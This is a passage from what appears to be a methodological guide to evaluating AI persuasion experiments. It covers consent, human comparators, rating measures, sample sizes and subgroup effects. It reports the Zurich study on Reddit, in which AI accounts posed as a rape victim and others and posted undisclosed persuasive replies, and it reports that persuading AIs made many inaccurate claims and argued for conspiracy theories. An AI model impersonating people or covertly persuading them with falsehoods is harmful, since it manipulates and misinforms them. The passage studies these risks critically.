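Help from a chatbot is harder to spot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. Researchers nearly always paid for assisted work, including all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions were known to ban AI.

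The rate in a persuasion chat could well be higher than 1%. Most of these workers also used other AI services, which the study didn't cover, and a chat requires open-ended typing, which is tempting to hand over to AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying doesn't prove that someone used AI, but many of the answers read as though a chatbot had written them.

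A few chatbots posing as human targets can distort a result. Suppose a persuader moves people by 12 points and these chatbots by 40. If 1% of the targets are chatbots, the measured effect is 12.3 points, and if 10% are, it is 14.8. If the chatbots instead stuck rigidly to their characters' opinions, the measured effect would be too small. Random assignment spreads the chatbots across the groups but doesn't remove them.

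Evaluators should record how participants type as well as what they write. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily catch careless AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent, though those agents still left traces in their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that typing patterns were the most effective test. Evaluators should decide whom to exclude before they see the results, or they may be tempted to drop targets whose results are inconvenient.

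### Consent

All participants in the policy chats gave informed consent, but the researchers didn't reveal which partners were AIs. This helps keep people's opinions of AI out of the comparison. The researchers also didn't ask targets afterwards to guess whether their partner was an AI, because most targets took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

Hiding that a persuader is an AI may matter less than researchers assume. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) states its finding in its title. But that finding may not carry over to live conversations, since people behave differently in games when they know they are playing with an AI. A fair compromise is to tell all targets that their partner could be a human or an AI, so that nobody can complain later that they didn't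 know an AI might be involved.

Researchers can also mention persuasion in the consent form without saying when it will happen or in which direction. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers also set up instant alerts for sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could step in.

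People can't consent to a study if they don't know they are in it. In April 2025 the moderators of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written replies there. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and the researchers' prompt falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

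The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They said that they had checked every comment for harm, that the topic was important, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. But people can agree to join an experiment without learning which messages come from an AI, as thousands did in the policy chats. The Zurich team could have tested persuasion this way, though with some loss of realism, because a forum user arguing about a view they chose to post is a more natural target than a paid volunteer.

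According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university described the risks as minimal and said suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

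Asking each user for consent would still have left out the forum's other members, who read the same threads and have to trust that the people in them are real. The interviewee in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compares the forum to a school, where a researcher asks the administration first. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI's comments, suggests that future rules might require community consultation and transparency about AI authorship, and prohibit impersonation. Researchers could consult the moderators and still run a blinded comparison, which labeling every AI comment would make impossible. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand.

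### First rating, random assignment and live matching

The first rating shows where each target started. In the first three experiments it was the average of three answers, which reduces the effect of one careless click. The drawback of asking beforehand is that the questions reveal the topic. If one group's first ratings are much higher than another's, the assignment to groups has probably gone wrong, because nobody has tried to persuade anyone yet.

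The random assignment came next. Human persuaders were logged in while the AI was running, so both kinds of conversation took place in the same sessions.

Live matching can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. An AI is always available, but a target assigned to a person may have to wait, and some never get a partner. If impatient people leave the queue, human persuaders end up with more patient targets than the AI does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the missed matches nor the longer waits changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. Assigning targets only when a human persuader is available would avoid the problem, because every target could then start immediately with either partner. At a minimum, an evaluator should report how many people in each group never got a conversation.

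### The conversation

The two parties took strict turns, for at least two turns and at most ten. Targets could leave after the second turn, and the chat closed if either side was inactive for four minutes. The minimum ensures that the target hears some of the case, and the maximum limits the cost and length of sessions. Strict turn-taking stops either party from sending several messages before the other can answer. If many chats stop at the minimum or time out, the evaluator is mostly measuring very short conversations.

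The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone and blocked human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. A persuader who pastes in a chatbot's answer can't serve as a human comparator, meaning a person given the same task as the AI so that the two can be compared. The researchers acknowledge that the restrictions also slowed people down, since a professional fundraiser working by text could normally paste in a prepared answer.

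Participants can get around a paste block by typing out an AI-generated answer from their phone. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested paste blocking and other measures in small surveys. The measures reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal someone typing long, polished paragraphs without a pause or a correction. Evaluators can also ask people not to use AI, but Rilla and colleagues warn that drawing attention to AI can make participants suspicious. This is a problem in persuasion conversations because the participant's partner may well be an AI.

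Targets in the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This is better than leaving them idle because, like the other targets, they spend time typing to an AI and then answer the same questions. The topic has to be far enough from the policy that the chat can't change anyone's view of the policy. If the control group's average rating moves a lot, the chat may not be neutral, or the questions may be unclear.

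### The second rating

After the chat, targets answered the same three questions again and rated their partner on seven scales. A higher rating on the three questions than before the chat might mean that targets changed their minds, or that they wanted to please the researchers. After reading arguments for higher rail fares for 14 minutes, for example, a target can guess which answer would count as a success.

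Subtracting the control group's change doesn't remove rating changes made out of politeness, because participants who chat about a neutral topic can't tell which way the researchers want the rating to go. Comparing the AI with human persuaders helps more, because both argue for the same stance and so give participants the same hint. If politeness adds three points to both groups' ratings, the difference between the groups stays the same.

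Inattentive targets answer more or less at random, which usually makes a real effect look smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen for engagement and excluded people who failed. Screening is safest before the persuader says anything, because a dull persuader could make an attentive person seem disengaged.

Dropout can also bias the result if it differs between groups. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched targets in each experiment never gave a usable second rating. In the first two experiments, more targets dropped out of the human-persuader groups than out of the AI or control groups. If the people who abandoned human persuaders were the most easily persuaded, their absence would exaggerate the AI's lead.

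The researchers checked this with Lee bounds, a method that assumes the worst about the missing people. If 96 of 100 targets finish with the AI and 94 of 100 finish with a person, the researcher removes the two targets with the highest final ratings from the AI group and recalculates the AI's lead. The researcher then puts them back, removes the two with the lowest ratings, and recalculates again. The true lead should lie between the two estimates, provided that having a human partner never makes anyone less likely to leave. In the policy chats, both estimates were above zero.

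### Debriefing

In a debriefing, researchers tell targets what they withheld, including whether the target's partner was an AI, what its instructions were and whether it said anything false. *The AI's Poker Face* gave participants the AI's instructions at the end and warned them that language models can give inaccurate information.

A general warning afterwards does little to correct specific false claims. In the policy chats, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether targets felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to targets feeling that they had learned a lot. An AI without limits on its messages made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a target told afterwards that some may be wrong has no way of knowing which.

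The debriefing should therefore list the false claims and correct them. Hackenburg and colleagues ran every persuader message through an automated fact-checker. A similar system could produce a list for each target, and a person could check it for mistakes. The evaluator can then ask targets about a few of those claims again, and if many still believe them, the debriefing hasn't worked.

The timing of debriefing is harder to get right. Targets who learn after their first session that their partner was an AI will be suspicious in their second, so disclosure may have to wait until their last. Limiting each person to one session, as in the donation experiment, avoids this problem. Follow-up surveys add another, because correcting false claims immediately may weaken the lasting effect that the researchers want to measure. It is still better to correct them immediately than to leave people misinformed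 for months to get a cleaner measurement. The follow-up would then measure the effect that remains after correction, which is arguably more interesting.

### Which humans to compare with

An AI that moves targets by 13 points may be an extraordinary persuader, or it may be no better than any reasonably informed stranger. Comparing it with human persuaders shows which is closer to the truth, but only if the humans are skilled and motivated. Hackenburg and colleagues used five groups, and all except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000.

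| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Prolific workers, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
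| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | The same debaters after 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead was 8.2 points over random laypeople but only 4.6 over elite debaters. The debaters also had the advantage of choosing the policy stances that every group had to argue for. A study that recruited only random laypeople could truthfully report that AI beats humans, but readers would probably imagine more skilled opponents.

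The last two rows understate how much the gap narrowed after coaching, because the researchers calculated them differently. The 4.1 compares coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the 4.6 uses the AI's average across three experiments. If both figures used the AI's result from the same experiment as the debaters, the AI's lead would fall from 6.0 points to 4.1.

As part of their coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the target, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant.

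None of the 318 estimates for individual humans (debaters who returned for coaching have two) was higher than the AI's average, and the best was 4 points below it. This result is not decisive, because most people had only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure anyone precisely. The statistical model therefore pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's average, but chance alone would produce about 16. Some human may be able to beat the AI at this task, but these data give no evidence of one.

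Older studies found AI and humans roughly equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The overall difference was 0.02 standard deviations and not significant, though results varied a lot between studies. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages, which gave the AI no chance to answer objections. The later result may therefore reflect both better models and a format that suits them.

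### Holding the AI to human speed

In the first experiment, elite debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a version that had to write messages of human length at human speed.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new limit each day to bring the overall average into line. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the AI's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already collected, the next limit is

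(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

For example, if the AI has averaged 64 words over the first 40% of conversations and the debaters' average is 54, the next limit is (54 − 25.6) / 0.6, or about 47 words. The final average was 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

The slower AI lost its lead over coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Targets found it more human, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points.

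This supports the view that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had linked an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders partly to emphatic words such as "absolutely", but in the policy chats the AI used fewer such words than the humans did.

The test changed message length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Testing long messages that arrive slowly would separate the two effects. Even when limited to short, slow messages, the AI matched some of the world's best debaters, who had about 16 hours of paid preparation. Evaluators should ideally test both the unrestricted AI, to see what people would face in practice, and the restricted one, to see whether it argues better than a human who writes the same amount.

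### Donations and the follow-up

The fourth experiment used money because moving a slider costs targets nothing. Targets talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

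Compared with the control group, targets gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and those who donated after talking to it gave more on average. These donations make it harder to dismiss the AI's lead as politeness on a rating scale, although £1 is very little to give up. The canvassers had to work by text, and the result might be different face to face on a doorstep.

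In September 2026 the researchers recontacted all the targets. Of those from the first three experiments, 2,782 rated their policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

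Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come from inattention or a wish to please. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 could have been real changes of mind that faded, or partly politeness, and the follow-up doesn't show which.

Targets from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

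## Measuring the change and deciding how many people to test

After the sessions, the evaluator has two ratings from each target and needs one measure of persuasion. Averaging the raw changes doesn't work if persuaders argued for different sides. A 15-point rise in one target's rating and a 15-point fall in another's would cancel out, even if both targets had moved towards their persuader's side.

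### From two ratings to one effect

The usual solution is to count movement towards the persuader as positive:

change = (after − before) × *s*

Here *s* is +1 if the persuader argued for the statement and −1 if the persuader argued against it. Suppose a target rates their agreement with a statement at 70, the persuader argues against it, and the target's rating falls to 55. The change is (55 − 70) × (−1), or +15. If the persuader had argued for the statement, the same two ratings would give −15.

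*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used this formula on a research platform called PersuasionTrace. The persuader, GPT-5, argued for the statement if the target started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. This gives every target at least 50 points of room to move, but it also inflates the measured persuasion. For example, if someone whose usual answer is 60 carelessly clicks 75, the persuader argues against the statement, and a return to 60 looks like 15 points of persuasion.

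Subtracting the control group's average change removes this error, as long as the evaluator assigns sides in the control group by the same rule. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* needed this correction because it included only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Their belief fell by 14.6 points after an AI argued against the theory and by 1.4 points after a control conversation, so the AI's effect was about 13 points.

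The control group has to be large enough to give a reliable average. PersuasionTrace's control group had nine people. If the standard deviation of individual changes (their typical distance from the average) is 20 points, the average for nine people is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

Many researchers use a regression instead of subtracting the first rating from the second. For the policy chats, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted each target's second rating from the first one, the issue, the group and the number of conversations the target had already had. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle, so if one person starts 10 points higher than another, the gap tends to shrink even if nobody persuades either of them. Subtracting the first rating ignores this drift, while a regression estimates how much of the gap remains. If the two sets of ratings are equally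 spread out and have a correlation of *r*, the regression needs (1 + *r*)/2 times as many people as subtraction for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, that is three quarters as many.

### Choosing an outcome

Ratings are easy to collect and sensitive enough to detect a move from 20 to 45, which might not change how someone votes. But moving a slider has no consequences for the target, who can do it just to be polite.

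When a choice has a right answer, the evaluator can pay targets for choosing it, so agreeing with the persuader out of politeness can lose them money. In MindGames, for instance, role-playing targets earned a dollar for the optimal choice. A right answer also shows whether the persuader left the target better or worse off. Most political questions have no right answer to reward. The PersuasionTrace statements were also largely matters of opinion, so Moore and colleagues had one group discuss a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. They hoped people would answer carefully because the decision mattered to them.

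Real actions take effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

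The AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first experiment, people also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that raised support for the petitions most also collected the most signatures, as they would have if opinions were a good guide to actions. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

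Correlations from so few data points are very imprecise. The 95% intervals here run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so there could still be a fairly strong link. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and differences that small are hard to distinguish from noise.

The results for giving people facts about the issue are more convincing. This strategy was the best of the eight at changing opinions and the worst at collecting signatures. An evaluator who measured only ratings would have picked it as the most dangerous.

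Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Someone can agree with a cause for years without signing anything, and a short conversation may be enough to prompt them.

The choice of outcome can also affect whether an AI seems equally good at spreading true and false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models changed participants' beliefs substantially in both directions. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the models' arguments against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while their arguments for it had little.

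Delayed ratings show whether a change lasts. Most of the AI's effect in the policy chats had disappeared when the researchers asked participants again months later, so a rating taken straight after a conversation is a poor measure of lasting influence. If the concern is a scam that takes ten minutes, though, the immediate effect matters more.

### Asking after every message

PersuasionTrace repeats the rating question after each of the persuader's messages, because two ratings can't show when a target changed their mind. In one part of the study, 84 people each had a four-turn conversation with GPT-5 about whether social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to group people whose ratings changed in similar ways.

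One group of 44 people ended about 4 points closer to the persuader on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, after moving a lot early on and then partway back. The average for all 84 people is about 23 points, which describes neither group well. An evaluator who stopped the conversations after the early shift would have reported a larger effect than one who let them finish.

The split into two groups may not reflect a real division, because the researchers told the algorithm to find two groups, and it would have done so even if people had been spread evenly between no change and a large one. They acknowledge that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall. Because everyone discussed the same statement, the pattern may not hold for other topics.

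Repeating the question may also alter the answers. Someone who has just answered 60 may answer 60 again to seem consistent, which hides persuasion. Someone else may realise what answer the researchers are looking for and give it. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change behaviour and encourage people to settle on an answer. An evaluator could measure the effect of repetition by randomly assigning half the targets to give ratings only before and after the conversation, then comparing their final ratings with the other half's.

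Researchers can avoid asking for the same rating twice by dropping the first rating and comparing the groups' final ratings, since random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. This is more reliable than asking people once, at the end, how much they changed their minds, because people often answer an easier question, such as how much they like the position now.

Dropping the first rating requires more people. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, final ratings after the standard version of the conversation had a standard deviation of 24.6 points. The published interval for the average change implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 20.7 points. Using final ratings alone would therefore take about 41% more people, because the number needed grows with the square of the standard deviation.

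### Could the measurement create the effect?

The best-known study of AI and conspiracy beliefs raised this question. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated topic. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second.

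The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no significant fading of the effect. Some people never answered the follow-up, so the researchers also repeated the analysis as if those people had gone back to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points.

*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the study, which it had published. According to Phelan, who summarised the notice for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers say their findings still hold after a reanalysis.

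In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Their summary still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months, but the exact figures above come from the original analysis. Evaluators can reduce the risk of such errors by writing their exclusion rules as code before collecting data, then publishing the code with the results.

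Even with clean data, the procedure might have produced some of the change. Participants rated their belief just after writing out their evidence, which could have temporarily strengthened or weakened that belief. The AI's summary often included that evidence, so someone could concede one detail and lower their rating while still believing the theory.

The same three researchers later tested these possibilities in *Just the Facts*. In the first experiment, 333 people went through the standard procedure, and other groups each went through a version with one feature changed. Five of these groups, with 129 to 164 people each, are shown below. The differences in the last column are adjusted for people's starting beliefs, and a negative number means belief fell less than in the standard version.

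| Version | Average fall in belief | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 10.9 points | – |
| Participants rated their belief before giving detailed evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |
| The rated summary left out their evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
| Participants were told they were having a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
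| The AI had to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The researchers varied when people rated their belief, what the summary contained and how the exchange was described, but none of these changes made a detectable difference. Removing the AI's evidence reduced the fall in belief by about two thirds. The measurement procedure therefore probably did not cause most of the fall.

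The procedure could still have contributed a few points. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half the standard effect. Based on the intervals, asking the questions in the usual order could have added almost 5 points, while including people's evidence in the summary probably added at most 1.6.

The group that knew the AI's aim provides some evidence that people weren't lowering their ratings to please the researchers. Knowing the aim should have led people with that motive to lower their ratings further, but belief fell slightly less in this group. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the warning may have made other people more resistant.

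The first experiment had no control conversation, so its 10.9-point change includes any change that would have happened without persuasion. The second had one, but more people dropped out after starting the standard conversation (5.1%) than after starting the control one (2.4%). When the researchers counted everyone who left as unmoved, the effect was still 12.5 points. This method is simpler than removing the most and least persuaded people in turn, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the policy chats, but it would overstate the effect if many of those who left would have moved away from the persuader's position.

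### How many people to test

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one so extreme less than 5% of the time. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *d* is the effect the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 20 points and an effect of 5 points, each group needs about 251 people. Halving the effect quadruples the number, because *d* is squared.

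Testing too few people makes a real effect easier to miss and exaggerates the effect when the result is significant. With 50 people per group, a real effect of 5 points would be significant only about 24% of the time. The estimate would have to reach about 7.8 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by more than half. Anyone who reads only the significant studies will think the AI is more persuasive than it is.

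The two groups can be different sizes. With *n*₁ people in one and *n*₂ in the other, the smallest difference that a study has 80% power to detect is about 2.8*σ* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). The question-order comparison had groups of 333 and 137 people and a standard deviation of 20.7, so the smallest detectable difference is just under 6 points, close to the researchers' own figure of 6 to 7.

Yes-or-no outcomes need more people for an effect of the same size. If about half of people sign a petition, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and detecting a 5-point increase takes about 1,570 people per group. The effects in the petition study were much larger, and about 240 people per group would be enough to detect an increase of 12.8 points. An evaluator should base the calculation on the outcome they will use, because a sample large enough for ratings may be far too small for actions.

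Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people for the policy chats as their budget and schedule allowed, rather than calculating a sample size in advance. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders. With a standard deviation of 20, that gives 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.5 points between two such groups. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take roughly 6,280 conversations per group. The experiment therefore showed that coaching didn't help the debaters much, but it couldn't rule out a small benefit.

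### Comparing subgroups

To find out whether an AI has a larger effect on people who trust it, an evaluator needs to measure the effect separately among trusting and sceptical people, then compare the two.

Each subgroup contains half the people, so the squared uncertainty of its effect is twice that of the overall effect. Comparing the two subgroups doubles this again. Detecting a difference between subgroups therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 5-point difference between subgroups takes about 1,005 people in each of the AI and control groups.

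Differences between subgroups are usually smaller than the overall effect. If the AI moves trusting people by 6.25 points and sceptical people by 3.75, its average effect is 5 points but the difference between the subgroups is 2.5. Detecting that difference takes about 4,019 people per group, 16 times as many as detecting the average effect. Finding no difference between subgroups in a study with 251 people per group is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

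### Several conversations with the same person

The sample-size formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but outcomes from the same person tend to be alike. The 19 canvassers in the policy chats held 975 conversations, about 51 each. A very gifted canvasser would have raised dozens of those results, so a different set of 19 might have produced a different average.

The standard adjustment divides the number of conversations by

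1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between persuaders. If *ρ* is 0.02, the divisor is 1 + 50.3 × 0.02, or about 2.006. The 975 conversations then carry as much information as about 486 independent ones. Even a small correlation matters when each person has many conversations.

Adding conversations per canvasser has diminishing returns. With *ρ* at 0.02, 19 canvassers cannot provide more information than 950 independent conversations, however many they have. If 38 canvassers shared the same 975 conversations, they would provide as much information as about 653 independent ones instead of 486. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually recruit more persuaders and give each of them fewer conversations.

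The value of 0.02 is an assumption, and it is probably too high here. Across the laypeople and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that individual persuaders' effects had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. If canvassers differ as little, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, *ρ* is 0.7² / 20², or about 0.001. The 975 conversations would then give as much precision as nearly 920 independent ones. But evaluators rarely know before a study how much persuaders differ, so planning with the larger value is safer.

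The same problem arises with targets. In the first three experiments, 4,055 targets held 16,088 conversations, about four each. This repetition matters little if each target talks to both an AI and a human, because a target's general tendency to agree raises both results and mostly cancels out in the comparison. It matters more if all of a target's conversations are in the same group. Likewise, PersuasionTrace's 504 ratings are not independent, because 84 people gave six each.

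An AI model also counts as one persuader. A thousand conversations with a single model can show how persuasive that model is, but they are weak evidence about AI in general. The policy chats used six models, so the AI's lead is less likely to be due to one unusually persuasive model.

### Separating the persuader, the target and the pair

An adjustment for repeated persuaders gives a more honest margin of error, but it doesn't show how much of a result is due to the persuader and how much to the target. Psychologists have a method for this called the social relations model, which they developed to study how people in a group see one another. Applied to persuasion, it divides each result into parts:

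result = overall average + persuader + target + pair + noise

The persuader part is how much better or worse this persuader does than other persuaders, averaged over all targets. The target part is how much more or less this target moves than other targets, averaged over all persuaders. The pair part is any effect specific to the combination, which might arise because the persuader happens to know a lot about the target's job.

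The hidden games in MindGames illustrate the calculation. The model is normally applied to individuals, but the calculation is the same for these figures, which compare two kinds of persuader and two kinds of target.

| Persuader | Won against the bot | Won against role-playing people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6% | 51% | 28.5% |
| People | 29% | 34% | 31.5% |
| Average | 17.5% | 42.5% | 30% |

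The overall average win rate is 30%. The persuader part is tiny, since o3's average is 1.5 points below that and the human persuaders' average is 1.5 points above. The target part is 12.5 points in either direction. From these parts alone, we would expect o3 to win 16% of its games against the bot (30 − 1.5 − 12.5) and 41% against people (30 − 1.5 + 12.5). It actually won 6% and 51%, so the pair part is 10 points in either direction.

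Knowing who the persuader was therefore barely helps predict the result unless one also knows the kind of target. The exact figures are uncertain because the games came from separate experiments and o3 played only 43 hidden games with people. But publishing a single average score for each persuader would make o3 and people look almost identical, even though one clearly did better with one kind of target and the other came out ahead with the other kind.

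To estimate these parts for individuals, an evaluator needs each persuader to meet several targets and each target to meet several persuaders. If a target meets only one persuader, the evaluator can't tell whether the target is easily persuaded or happened to suit that persuader. To separate the pair part from noise, the evaluator also needs at least two results from the same pair, for example from conversations about two different policies.

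The analysis of the policy chats had separate terms for persuaders and targets but none for pairs, so any special fit between two people was counted as noise. That was reasonable for a study of average effects. An evaluator who suspects that a model is unusually good with certain people should plan from the start to test the same pairs more than once and record what those people have in common, because a large target or pair part doesn't explain why some people or pairs differ from others.

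## Which characteristics of the target change the result

Some targets may move much further than others because they disagreed more to begin with, knew less about the issue or trusted AI more. Any of these moderators can change both AI's effect, which is how far the AI moves people compared with a control conversation, and AI's lead, which is how much further it moves them than human persuaders do. A moderator can increase one and decrease the other, as in this invented example about rail fares.

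| Targets | AI's effect | Human persuaders' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know little about fares | 16 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| People who know a lot about fares | 10 points | 3 points | 7 points |

AI shifts the views of people who know little about a topic more than those of people who know a lot. But its advantage over human persuaders is larger among people who know a lot, because humans barely persuade them. A regulator who wants to know whom a chatbot could mislead needs the size of AI's effect on each group, while a charity deciding whether to replace its canvassers with AI needs the difference between AI's effect and a human's.

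When either number differs between groups of targets, the cause is hard to find. Researchers can randomly assign who talks to an AI, but not how old or well informed someone is, so another difference between the groups may be responsible. Conspiracy believers and sceptics, for example, differ in many psychological traits besides the belief itself. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting people who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigning the AI to argue for or against it. Evidence about causes is better for things researchers can assign, such as what they tell the target about the AI.

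### When the scale runs out of room

A target who starts at 90 on a 100-point agreement scale can rise by only 10 points. Suppose that, if the scale had no upper limit, an AI would raise anyone's score by 15 points and a human persuader would raise it by 8. The AI's measured lead would be 7 points with a target who starts at 40, but only 2 with a target who starts at 90. An evaluator could easily mistake this effect of the scale for evidence that AI has little advantage with people who already agree.

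The AI's lead over a human persuader can shrink when targets start closer to the top of the scale, even if nobody reaches 100. Suppose the AI always closes 20% of the distance to 100 and the human closes 10%. A target who starts at 20 moves 16 points with the AI and 8 with the human, while a target who starts at 80 moves 4 and 2. The lead shrinks from 8 points to 2, although the AI moves the target twice as far as the human does in both cases.

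People with low initial ratings may move most because they are easier to persuade in general, or only because they have more room to move up the scale. A good check is to have half the persuaders argue against the statement. In that half, people with low ratings will still move most if they are easier to persuade, but people with high ratings will move most if the difference was only room on the scale.

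### Prior views and knowledge

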